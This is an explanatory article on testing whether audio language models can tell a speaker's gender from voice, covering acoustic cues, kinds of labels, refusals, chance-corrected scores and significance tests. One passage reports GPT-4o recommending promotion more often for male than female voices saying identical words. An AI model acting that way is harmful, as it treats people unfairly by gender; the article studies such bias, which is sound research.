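# Measuring whether audio language models can tell a speaker's gender from voice: correcting for chance and accounting for refusals

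## What is being measured when an audio model is asked for a speaker's gender?

An audio language model takes sound as input without first turning speech into text. A user can talk to it, or attach a recording and type a question about it. Because the model receives the sound itself, its reply can depend on how a person speaks as well as on the words, and most voices reveal the speaker's gender. To test whether a model can tell a speaker's gender, researchers usually give it a few seconds of speech, ask whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and compare the reply with a label.

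Researchers run the test for conflicting reasons. Several prominent benchmarks treat gender recognition as a listening skill, so a higher score counts as progress. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a privacy leak, since the model extracts a personal attribute the speaker never stated. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measures it as a step towards biased treatment, because a model can treat women's and men's voices differently only if it receives some cue to gender.

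### From sound wave to answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. The technical report *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a common way of processing them. Software moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each position. Wang and colleagues give the general formula for the number of positions as (T − w)/h, rounded down, plus 1, where T is how many numbers the recording contains, w is how many the window covers and h is how many it moves at each step. A ten-second clip has 160,000 numbers, the window covers 400 and each step moves it 160, so there are 998 positions.

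A neural network called the encoder then turns the slices into a shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers). HyperCLOVA's encoder produces 25 vectors a second, or 250 for the ten-second clip. Some models use fewer. *Voxtral* (2025) describes an adapter, a small network after the encoder, that reduces 50 vectors a second to 12.5, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 6.25. The model also turns the typed question into a series of vectors. It joins the two series end to end and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the joined series and the tokens it has already generated.

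The model generates the word "female" by the same process as any other word, without a dedicated gender classifier. Its answer can therefore depend on the phrasing of the question, other text in the prompt and training that discourages certain replies.

In a cascaded system, by contrast, a separate speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only that text, as *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way. If a man and a woman read out the same sentence and the recogniser transcribes both correctly, the language model receives identical input and cannot tell them apart. It can still guess a speaker's gender from the words, for example when a Spanish speaker uses the feminine ending in *cansada* (tired).

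An audio language model may not make good use of the sound it receives. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four of these models with cascaded systems, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. On recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, where tone of voice ought to help, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio scored 43.6%, while a cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper and a text model scored 51.8%. Billa did not test gender, which is a much plainer property of a voice than emotion, but the result is a reason to test how well audio models identify it.

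### What in a voice carries gender

The most important cue is pitch, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (cycles per second). The next is the set of resonances of the throat and mouth, called formants, which give a voice its timbre. *Rethinking the frequency code* gives the standard account, in which the vocal folds produce a buzz and the vocal tract above them filters it. The two cues can therefore vary separately, so a person can have a high-pitched voice with low resonances.

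Pitch and vocal tract length differ between the sexes mainly because of puberty. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* (Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012) gives average pitches of about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women, and average vocal tract lengths of 18 and 15 centimetres. A simple model treats the vocal tract as a tube of length L, closed at one end, whose neighbouring resonances, or formants, lie c/2L apart, where c is the speed of sound. If c is 350 metres a second, the spacing is about 972 Hz for the longer tract and 1,167 Hz for the shorter, so the male formants are 17% closer together. In the paper's recordings of speakers reading vowels, the measured spacings were 1,022 Hz for men and 1,182 Hz for women.

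*Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 recent studies and found pitch to be the strongest predictor of the gender that listeners perceive. The role of voice quality is less clear. Earlier work links breathiness to femininity in some experiments but finds no significant contribution in others. In whispered speech, which has no pitch because the vocal folds do not vibrate, the second formant became a key cue.

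Averages hide a good deal of overlap. *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices* cites ranges of 60 to 260 Hz for men and 128 to 520 Hz for women, so a pitch anywhere between 128 and 260 Hz could belong to either. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* gives means and standard deviations, a measure of spread, for two kinds of speech:

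| Speakers | Reading aloud: mean pitch (standard deviation) | Phone interview: mean pitch (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 189 Hz (29) | 171 Hz (36) |
| Men | 123 Hz (28) | 133 Hz (42) |
| Non-binary speakers | 157 Hz (51) | 146 Hz (71) |

If pitch follows a bell curve within each group, a rule that calls reading voices above 156 Hz female and the rest male would misclassify about one speaker in eight. For the phone interviews, a cut-off midway between the two means would misclassify roughly three in ten. Human listeners do far better because they also use the other cues. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites evidence that people can identify a speaker's sex from a fragment of a vowel lasting less than two cycles of the vocal folds.

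Some of what makes a voice sound male or female is learned behaviour rather than anatomy. When Cartei and colleagues asked men to sound as feminine as possible, their average pitch on vowels rose from 108 to 152 Hz, and their formants moved further apart. Boys speak with lower formants than girls even before puberty, when their vocal tracts hardly differ.

### What the label stands for

A test needs a correct answer for each voice, and that answer could be any of four things. The first is sex, a physical trait that shapes the larynx and vocal tract. The second is gender identity, a person's own sense of their gender. The third is perceived gender, which is what listeners report on hearing the voice. The fourth is intended gender, which applies to synthetic voices. A synthetic voice has no body or identity, so its label can only be the gender its makers intended.

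Published tests mix different kinds of gender label. Holtermann and colleagues describe their 1,370 clips as coming from self-identified female and male speakers, but 400 of the clips are synthetic, and 500 come from a corpus of British dialects that supplies its own gender annotations. Wang and colleagues took most of their labels from lecturers' official biographies and public records, and human reviewers checked the extraction. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, used only synthetic voices and ran two automatic gender classifiers over all 180 recordings. Neither classifier ever contradicted the intended gender. This is a sensible check, but it shows only how the voices sound to classifiers, not anyone's identity.

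The choice of label makes little difference for most cisgender speakers, whose gender identity matches the sex assigned to them at birth, but it matters a great deal for transgender speakers. Rosi and McGettigan report that listeners often rate transgender women's voices as more masculine than those of cisgender women and slightly less masculine than those of cisgender men. If most listeners hear a transgender woman's voice as male and a model answers "male", the answer is wrong when scored against her self-identification but right when scored against perceived gender. Both scores are defensible, but the first measures whether the model misgenders the speaker, while the second measures whether it agrees with human listeners.

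Better acoustic analysis cannot close that gap, because a voice does not fully convey a speaker's identity. A near-perfect score against self-identified labels, such as the 99% that Holtermann and colleagues report for Google's Gemini Pro, therefore suggests that the sample contains few speakers whose gender identity is hard to tell from their voice. It does not mean that the model has a 99% chance of addressing the next caller correctly. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) lists transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments as groups for whom inferring gender from voice is particularly risky.

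A two-way label is an even bigger problem for non-binary speakers, because neither answer is correct for them. Researchers usually leave them out. According to the speech translation study, this is mainly because there is little recorded speech to test on. Even among the 45 studies of gender-diverse voices in Rosi and McGettigan's review, only 13 included speakers they identified as non-binary.

### Four ways a trial can end

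A model given a clip and asked for the speaker's gender may name the gender on the label or the other one. It may also refuse, which here means openly declining to state the speaker's gender. Or it may give a non-committal reply that neither names a gender nor declines to, such as a description of the speaker's accent or a remark that the voice sounds pleasant.

*Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) gives enough figures to work out the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Models could answer M, F or, for unclear cases, X. Qwen2-Audio was correct on 81.5% of clips, the refusal rate was 10.1%, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong. These categories still need careful interpretation, because an X may express uncertainty about the voice, whereas a model that says it does not guess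 people's gender is following a policy.

Other studies do not report non-committal replies separately. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio gave the correct gender on 4.26% of clips and refused on 63.44%, which leaves 32.3% unexplained. Many of these remaining replies were probably non-committal. If all of them had named the wrong gender, the model would have been right on only about 12% of the clips it answered, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test.

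How researchers treat replies outside the permitted options can reverse a finding. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested SALMONN-13B, which gave such replies on roughly a fifth of the speaker-identity items. With those items dropped, its accuracy was 60%, which suggests some ability to tell speakers' gender. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted options, which yields an answer for every item. Accuracy then fell to 45.3%, slightly worse than guessing, so the test no longer showed any such ability.

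### Detecting, saying and using

Asking a model for a speaker's gender measures the answers it gives. To test whether its internal vectors contain gender information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on those vectors while leaving the model unchanged. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on 2,000 labelled clips and tested them on 500 others. The best probe identified speaker gender from Qwen2-Audio's encoder with 94.6% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 87.8% accurate. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the researchers picked the best layer. Still, the encoder retained gender information even though it came from Whisper, a model built for transcription. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports similar results for three widely used speech encoders, with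 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 where chance would give 0.50.

The gap between what a model detects and what it says can be much wider. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, a probe recovered speaker gender from Qwen2-Audio perfectly, and the information was still intact when it reached the language model. Yet when text in the prompt contradicted the audio, such as by claiming that a female speaker was male, the model's answers overwhelmingly followed the text. A wrong answer in that setting is not evidence that the model failed to detect the speaker's gender.

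Using gender is a separate behavior, in which a model's answers to some other question may shift with the speaker's voice, whether or not anyone mentions gender. A study by He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the employee. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices (13 of 20) and 34.8% of the female voices (8 of 23). The sample is small, and some variations of the set-up showed less bias or none. But the design suits the purpose, because the words are identical and only the voices can explain a difference.

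A model can do poorly when asked directly for a speaker's gender and still use gender information in another task. Al Ali and colleagues retrained the encoder of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni to remove gender information. The model's accuracy on the direct question, across all clips, dropped from 96.4% to 50.8%, which looks like guessing. When asked to describe speakers' voices, the same retrained model used the correct pronoun in 72% of cases.

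## Why does raw accuracy overstate detection, and how is it corrected?

Holtermann and colleagues asked eight audio language models that were current in November 2025 to infer the speaker's gender in 1,370 clips, which average about 12 seconds. Of these clips, 400 are synthetic, 500 come from a corpus of British dialects (50 from each gender in each of five accents), and 470 come from the Speech Accent Archive, where every speaker reads the same text. From the archive, the researchers kept only native English speakers and paired men and women whose ages differ by no more than five years.

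The test pairs each clip of a man with a clip of similar length in which a woman of similar age and accent says the same words, giving 685 clips of each gender. A model that uses only the words cannot do better than chance, because if it answers consistently, it will get exactly one clip in each pair right.

Gemini Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time, for both women and men. Voxtral was right 53.5% of the time and Llama-Omni 36%. Gemini Pro got roughly 1,356 clips right, Voxtral 733 and Llama-Omni 493, while tossing a coin for each clip would get about 685 right. The researchers left out GPT-4o Audio because it consistently declined to answer.

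Voxtral's 53.5% accuracy is only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, so it does not mean that Voxtral can detect gender about half the time. This is why Holtermann and colleagues write that "raw accuracy overestimates meaningful detection ability" and report performance relative to the 50% baseline. They give no formula for this, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

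### Taking out the lucky guesses

The usual correction comes from a simple model of how answers arise. Suppose a model recognises the speaker's gender on a share d of the clips and always answers those correctly. On the rest it has no idea and guesses, and each guess has a probability c of being right. If it picks evenly between two answers, c is 0.5. Its accuracy a is then the recognised share plus the lucky guesses:

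a = d + (1 − d)c

Subtracting c from both sides gives a − c = d(1 − c), and so

d = (a − c)/(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, this becomes d = 2a − 1. For example, a model that recognises 60 speakers out of 100 will guess at the other 40 and get about 20 right, which makes 80 correct answers. The formula then gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

In a two-way test, wrong guesses and lucky guesses are equally common on average, so subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones corrects for lucky guesses. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the corrected score is 80 − 20 = 60. Teachers have long marked true-or-false exams this way. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the method to 1920, and a version for n options to a 1924 publication by Holzinger. Holzinger's score is R − W/(n − 1), where R is the number of right answers and W the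 number of wrong ones. If nobody skips a question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives exactly (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c = 1/n is the accuracy expected by chance.

Researchers who study human perception use the same correction. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring objects make a target harder to recognise, calls it a popular transformation. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* uses the version for two choices, which is twice the proportion correct minus 1. *MuseBench* (2026), an AI benchmark on audiovisual art, gives the formula (a − c)/(1 − c) and calls the result "chance-adjusted accuracy". Holtermann and colleagues also use the term "chance-adjusted", so they probably meant this formula.

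Still, "relative to this baseline" could describe other calculations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's language model Gopher, simply subtracts the chance level from the accuracy. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) divides the accuracy by the chance level. The three methods give very different numbers:

| Model | Raw accuracy | Chance subtracted: a − c | Divided by chance: a/c | Rescaled: (a − c)/(1 − c) |
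| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Omni | 36% | −14 | 0.72 | −28 |
| Voxtral | 53.5% | 3.5 | 1.07 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 99% | 49 | 1.98 | 98 |

Only rescaling gives guessing a score of 0 and a perfect model a score of 100. On a two-way test, subtracting chance from accuracy gives a perfect model a score of 50, and dividing accuracy by chance gives it a score of 2.

The published figures of 36%, 53.5% and 99% are almost certainly raw accuracies rather than adjusted scores. Holtermann and colleagues describe Voxtral's result as near chance, which fits a raw accuracy of 53.5%. An adjusted score of 53.5 would correspond to a raw accuracy of nearly 77%, which is well above chance.

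The researchers also used a threshold of 80% "detection accuracy" to separate models that detect gender well from those that do not, but it is harder to tell whether this figure is raw or adjusted. A raw accuracy of 80% equals 60 on the adjusted scale, while an adjusted score of 80 equals a raw accuracy of 90%. Models with a raw accuracy between 80% and 90% would therefore count as good detectors if the threshold is raw and poor ones if it is adjusted. Qwen2-Audio would be among them if it performed as it did in two other tests, where Al Ali and colleagues measured 81.5% and Glazer and colleagues 87.8%. Each of the three scores in the table falls on the same side of the threshold under either reading.

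Guessing causes the same problem for exam pass marks. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with five options per question. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will get a raw score of 60% on average, so a 60% pass mark requires knowing 50% of the answers. If the pass mark stays at 60%, candidates need to know 60% of the answers under Holzinger's formula and 75% under plain right-minus-wrong marking. When the pass mark was adjusted to each scale in the simulation, exactly the same candidates passed under all three methods.

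### What the adjusted score means

Under the recognise-or-guess model, Voxtral's score of 7 would mean that it recognised the gender of 7 speakers in 100 and guessed for the other 93. A significance test is needed to tell whether 7 differs reliably from 0. Gemini Pro's score of 98 would mean that it guessed for only 2 speakers in 100.

Llama-Omni's corrected score of −28 doesn't fit the correction's assumptions, since a model can't recognise a negative share of speakers. A bias towards one answer can't explain the score, because a model that always answers "female" would still get 50% on a balanced test. Llama-Omni may have named the wrong gender more often than the right one, in which case its answers carry information about the voice, and swapping them all would raise its accuracy from 36% to 64%. Or it may have given no usable answer on many clips. Holtermann and colleagues sorted replies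 into correct, incorrect and refused, so the 36% may be a share of all clips, including refusals. A model that guessed on 72% of clips and gave no answer on the other 28% would have a raw accuracy of 36%. Missing answers seem the more likely explanation, because there is no obvious reason for a model to detect gender and then reverse it.

The derivation also assumes that recognition is all or nothing, which is its weakest assumption. Kanzow and colleagues point out that most exam candidates have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. A voice can likewise give partial information about gender. The simple pitch rule with a cut-off at 156 Hz classifies about seven in eight reading voices correctly, which gives an adjusted score of 75. The rule treats every clip in the same way, and its mistakes are men with unusually high voices and women with unusually low ones, so the score does not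 mean that it recognises 75% of speakers and guesses at random for the rest.

Psychologists call the all-or-nothing account a high-threshold model. The main alternative is signal detection theory, in which each voice produces a noisy reading on a scale from male to female. Readings for men and women form two overlapping bell curves, and the listener answers according to which side of a cut-off the reading falls on. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, explain why most researchers prefer this theory.

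The two accounts make different predictions about a listener who starts to favour one answer. Take a listener who is right about 80% of men and 80% of women, and suppose it begins to lean towards "male":

- On the high-threshold model, it recognises 60% of speakers and guesses at the rest. If it now guesses "male" three times out of four, it will be right about 90% of men and 70% of women. Its accuracy remains 80% and its adjusted score remains 60.
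- On signal detection theory, the centres of the two bell curves lie 1.68 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off moves by half a standard deviation, the listener will be right about 91% of men and 63% of women. Its accuracy falls to 77% and its adjusted score to 54, although it hears exactly as well as before.

Researchers can test the two models by shifting the listener's bias step by step and plotting the share of men it calls male against the share of women it calls male. The high-threshold model predicts a straight line, and signal detection theory predicts a curve. Morales and colleagues report that experiments on human vision, hearing and memory typically produce the curve. Their evidence is about people, but an audio language model also works with graded quantities, so signal detection theory seems the more natural account there too.

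On a balanced test where the model answers every clip, the adjusted score, 2a − 1, is the difference between how often the model says "male" for men and how often it says "male" for women. A model that says "male" for 80% of men and 20% of women scores 60, and one that says it equally often for both scores 0. This interpretation doesn't depend on how the model decides, so it is safer than treating the score as a count of recognised speakers.

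### Four related statistics

Studies of gender detection may report various other statistics. Let m and f be the shares of men and women, respectively, that the model identifies correctly. Let p be the share of men in the test and q the share of clips on which the model answers "male".

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two shares, (m + f)/2.

**Youden's J** is m + f − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Because 1 − f is the share of women the model calls male, J equals the share of men it calls male minus the share of women it calls male. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, note that the philosopher Charles Peirce published the measure in 1884, before Youden did in 1950.

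**Cohen's kappa** is (a − e)/(1 − e). It has the same form as the correction for guessing, but replaces the fixed chance level c with e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the expected accuracy if the model kept its totals of "male" and "female" answers but assigned them at random.

**The Matthews coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between labels and answers when both are coded as 0 or 1. Chicco and colleagues show that it equals J multiplied by the square root of p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)).

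On a balanced test without refusals, J and kappa both equal 2a − 1. When half the speakers are men, overall accuracy a is the average of m and f, so J = m + f − 1 = 2a − 1. For kappa, substituting p = 0.5 into the expression for e gives e = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5, whatever the value of q, so kappa is (a − 0.5)/0.5 = 2a − 1. *Never mind the metrics* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) also proves that kappa and J coincide on balanced labels. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) concludes that, on balanced data, picking the model with the highest accuracy, kappa or J leads to the same choice.

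The proof for kappa assumes that every answer is either "male" or "female". It doesn't hold when a model refuses to answer for some clips, because the numbers of "male" and "female" answers no longer add up to the total number of clips.

The Matthews coefficient can differ from J even on a balanced test. When p = 0.5, the factor multiplying J is 1 only if the model answers "male" and "female" equally often. Otherwise the factor is larger than 1, so the coefficient is further from zero than J.

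### When the test is unbalanced

Holtermann and colleagues avoided most of these complications by pairing their clips. Many speech collections have more speakers of one gender than the other, which can make 2a − 1 a very inaccurate estimate of detection.

Suppose a test contains 80 clips of men and 20 of women, and a model answers "male" every time. Its accuracy is 80%, and 2a − 1 gives an adjusted score of 60%, even though the model has detected nothing, since it would give the same answers without the audio.

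The model identifies all the men (m = 1) and none of the women (f = 0), so Youden's J is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With p = 0.8 and q = 1, the expected accuracy e is 0.8, the same as the model's actual accuracy, so kappa is also 0. The Matthews coefficient's formula divides by zero here because the model's answers never vary, and researchers usually set the result to 0.

The next table compares this model with three others that also have a raw accuracy of 80%. The last three columns are multiplied by 100 to match the scale of the adjusted scores.

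| Test and answers | 2a − 1 | Balanced accuracy | J | Kappa | Matthews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 men, 50 women; 40 of each correct | 60 | 80% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 men, 50 women; 50 men and 30 women correct | 60 | 80% | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 80 men, 20 women; always "male" | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 80 men, 20 women; 64 men and 16 women correct | 60 | 80% | 60 | 49 | 51 |

Raw accuracy alone cannot separate the third model from the fourth. Separating them requires m and f. If c is raised to 0.8, the score a model gets by always giving the more common answer, the formula (a − c)/(1 − c) gives the third model a 0. But it also gives a 0 to the fourth, which correctly identifies 80% of men and 80% of women and so can clearly tell them apart.

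Kappa and the Matthews coefficient do separate them, but they score the fourth model lower than the first, even though both are right about the same share of each gender. Chicco and colleagues would defend this, because they favour the Matthews coefficient for being high only when a model identifies most members of both groups and most of its answers of each kind are right. The fourth model answers "female" for 16 women and 16 men, so half of those answers are wrong. That matters to anyone planning to rely on its "female" answers in a setting where 80% of speakers are men.

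But the share of men in a test usually depends on the researchers' choice or on which recordings they could get, and is unrelated to what the model can hear. Despite the title of their paper, Chicco and colleagues agree that J and balanced accuracy are the right measures of how far a model is from guessing. They give the example of three students who copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. In every case J equals the share copied, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". They also recommend J for comparing results from different datasets. In their example, a classifier that gets 70% of each group right on a balanced dataset has a Matthews coefficient of 0.4. A better classifier, which gets 80% of each group right, has a coefficient of only 0.3 because its dataset is very unbalanced. J ranks the two correctly,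 with 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view about choosing between language models used as judges, for instance to decide whether a reply breaks a safety rule. In one case, only 8.3% of the replies were violations. One judge was 90% accurate but caught 57% of the violations. The other was 85% accurate, caught 76% of them, and had the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

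They reject kappa, partly because it changes with the make-up of the test and partly because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the true answers are known. The first objection is sound, as the table shows. The second goes too far if it is taken to cover every correction for chance, because guessing also scores 0 on J, which makes J easier to interpret than raw accuracy.

Collot and colleagues also give J a practical meaning. When a model is used to compare the share of women in two groups of speakers, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose a model labels 80% of women and 80% of men correctly, which gives it a J of 0.6, and someone uses it on two radio archives where 30% and 40% of the speakers are women. The model will label 38% and 44% of the speakers female, so the real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.

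### What the correction leaves unchanged

On a single balanced test, converting accuracy to 2a − 1 doubles the gaps between models but keeps their order, so Gemini Pro stays ahead of Voxtral and Voxtral ahead of Llama-Omni. Because the conversion is linear, it also leaves the scores' linear correlation with any other measure unchanged. Holtermann and colleagues compare each model's detection score with a measure of its gender bias, and a correlation across those models would be the same with raw or adjusted scores. Grouping the models by whether they score above or below a fixed threshold could change the result, unless the threshold were converted too.

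Correcting for chance changes the ratios between models' scores. Gemini Pro's raw accuracy is less than twice Voxtral's, but its adjusted score is 14 times as high. The adjusted ratio better reflects what the two models can detect, but its exact value deserves little weight because a small change in Voxtral's accuracy would change it a lot. If Voxtral had scored 52% instead of 53.5%, the ratio would have been about 25.

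Correcting for chance preserves the order of scores only within one test. A score of 60% on a two-way question adjusts to 20, while 50% on a four-way question adjusts to 33, so the lower raw score is the better performance. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machinery, corrects for chance because its question formats have different chance levels. *Scaling Language Models* looked at 62 tasks with between two and thirty-four options each, and found that scores correlated more strongly with model size after the chance level was subtracted. The correction can therefore change correlations when the data come from several tests, although it has no effect on them within one test.

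Switching statistics can also change how models rank on a single test. Chicco and colleagues compared four classifiers that tried to distinguish colon cancer patients from healthy people, on a dataset where patients were the majority. The classifier with the highest J (0.444) had the lowest Matthews coefficient (0.408).

### Adding a "cannot tell" option

Some tests let the model say that it cannot tell. This seems a minor change, but it makes the chance level uncertain.

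A model that picks at random among "male", "female" and "cannot tell" will be right a third of the time if every clip is labelled male or female. The chance level c is then 1/3, and the correction becomes (3a − 1)/2, where a is raw accuracy. A raw accuracy of 80% adjusts to 70, compared with 60 when c = 1/2, and 53.5% adjusts to 30 instead of 7. In the test by Al Ali and colleagues, which allowed the answer X for unclear cases, Qwen2-Audio's 81.5% becomes 72 with c = 1/3 and 63 with c = 1/2.

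Neither chance level is right for every model. A model that never uses the extra option and guesses at random between "male" and "female" will still be right half the time, so it scores 25 on the three-way scale without detecting anything. A model that picks "cannot tell" on 80% of clips and guesses on the rest will be right only 10% of the time and score −35. In general, a model that guesses whenever it names a gender has an expected accuracy of (1 − u)/2, where u is the share of clips on which it picks "cannot tell". This may be relevant to Llama-Omni, because Holtermann and colleagues call its 36% "near chance level", and 36% is much closer to one third than to the 50% they state as chance.

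An old remedy from exam marking is to give partial credit for blank answers. Kanzow and colleagues trace it to 1951, when Lindquist proposed awarding 1/n of a point for each omitted question, where n is the number of answer options. On a two-way gender test, each "cannot tell" would earn half a point. A model that guesses would then average 50% however often it answered "cannot tell", so a chance level of c = 0.5 would be correct again. The adjusted score becomes the share of clips the model gets right minus the share it gets wrong. However, a model that always answers "cannot tell" also scores 0, so the score does not distinguish it from one that always guesses.

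Researchers can also check the chance level by experiment. *FactoryBench* includes a baseline without a language model that should score about 0 after correction. It scored 4.3% and −0.2% on the first two levels and 6.2% on the third, where the researchers traced the excess to one type of question that was scored too leniently. Researchers could check a gender test in the same way by running random answers through its scoring software. This could reveal, for example, a script that searches replies for the word "male" and also finds it inside "female".

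## When does a score differ reliably from guessing?

Voxtral named the right gender for about 733 of the 1,370 clips in the test by Holtermann and colleagues. Coin tosses would get 685 right on average, but the number would vary from one set of tosses to the next, so the gap of about 48 clips could be luck.

The binomial test calculates how likely guessing is to produce a score at least as far from half as the observed one. If every clip is a separate coin toss, the probability of exactly k right answers in n clips is the number of ways to choose k clips out of n, divided by 2ⁿ. The test adds these probabilities for every score at least that far from half. The total is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

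For large n the probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 1,370 clips that is 18.5 clips, or 1.35 percentage points of accuracy. Voxtral got 48 more clips right than the 685 expected from guessing, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the average (z = 2.6). A coin would land at least that far from 685, in either direction, about 1% of the time. If the clips are independent, Voxtral does better than guessing.

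A confidence interval also shows how much better than guessing a score is. The usual 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy. For Voxtral, it runs from 50.9% to 56.1%, or from about 2 to 12 on the chance-adjusted scale. By this measure, Voxtral does better than guessing, but only slightly. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends intervals over significance tests because they show the size of the difference.

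Intervals are just as useful when a score is exactly 50%. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), LFM2-Audio scored 50.0% on gender, and the paper's totals imply 60 clips per model. The interval runs from about 38% to 62%, or −25 to 25 after adjusting for chance, so LFM2-Audio might detect gender better than Voxtral does.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable on small tests, especially for scores near 0% or 100%. Qwen3-Omni scored 98.3% in the same study, or 59 clips out of 60, and the formula gives an upper limit of 101.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, a common alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, gives 91.1% to 99.7%.

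### When clips are not independent

Both calculations assume that success on one clip has no bearing on success on another, which is not true when speakers are repeated. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of spoken requests with 2,071 clips in total, but only nine synthetic voices, four female and five male. A model that mistakes one of the female voices for a man's will get about a quarter of the female clips wrong. For a guesser, the formula gives a standard error (the standard deviation of the accuracy) of 1.1 points on 2,071 clips. But if a model always gives the same answer to the same voice, and those answers are unrelated to gender, the test is equivalent to nine independent guesses and the standard error is about 17 points.

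Most cases are less extreme. If each speaker contributes m clips, and the correlation between being right on one of a speaker's clips and being right on another is ρ, the effective sample size is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, if 137 speakers contribute ten clips each and the correlation between clips from the same speaker is 0.27, the 1,370 clips carry as much information as 400 independent clips. With 400 clips the standard error is 2.5 points, so Voxtral's z falls to 1.4 and its p-value rises to about 16%. The interval becomes 48.6% to 58.4%, which includes 50%. Voxtral's result is significant only if the effective sample is at least 784 clips.

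The real figure depends on the mix of recordings. The 470 clips from the Speech Accent Archive probably come from nearly as many speakers, but the 400 synthetic clips probably come from very few voices, because Ambilduke and colleagues' filtered version of the same synthetic source has about six voices per text.

All 470 archive clips contain the same words, so if those words prompt a model to comment on accent instead of gender, it may fail on all of them together. Matching men and women stops the sentence from favouring either gender, but the result may not hold for other sentences.

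Matched pairs can make a result more certain. A model that goes consistently by the words alone gives both clips in a pair the same answer, so it scores exactly 50% with no random variation. Only pairs in which a model gets both clips right or both wrong can move the score. Voxtral's 733 correct answers imply 48 more pairs with both right than with both wrong. Random guessing would produce about 342 pairs of these two kinds, which gives the same z of 2.6 as before. But if Voxtral gave the same answer to both voices in most pairs, there might be only 100 such pairs, 74 with both right and 26 with both wrong. Then z = (74 − 26)/√100 = 4.8. The pairing could therefore strengthen Voxtral's result while the repeated voices weaken it, and only the clip-by-clip answers would show which effect is larger.

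Asking about the same clip several times adds answers without adding speakers. Holtermann and colleagues worded each type of question three ways. Treating the answers as 4,110 independent trials would raise Voxtral's z to 4.5. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. It takes this figure from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

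This problem could affect the bias results of Holtermann and colleagues. For each model, they collected 49,320 choices between stereotyped job titles, using 1,370 clips, 12 pairs of titles and 3 wordings. They then calculated a log odds ratio, which measures how strongly the choices are associated with speaker gender (0 means no association). The published standard errors are about 0.02, roughly what 49,320 independent answers would give. If the true errors were three times as large, Gemini Pro's z would fall from 34 to about 11 and remain clearly significant, but the z for MERaLiON-1, an open model, would fall from 4.4 to about 1.5 and no longer be significant.

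### Resampling speakers

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by using the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data itself. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of speech encoders, gives a typical procedure. The researchers pick speakers at random, with replacement, and take all of each chosen speaker's data. They recalculate the result, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of results.

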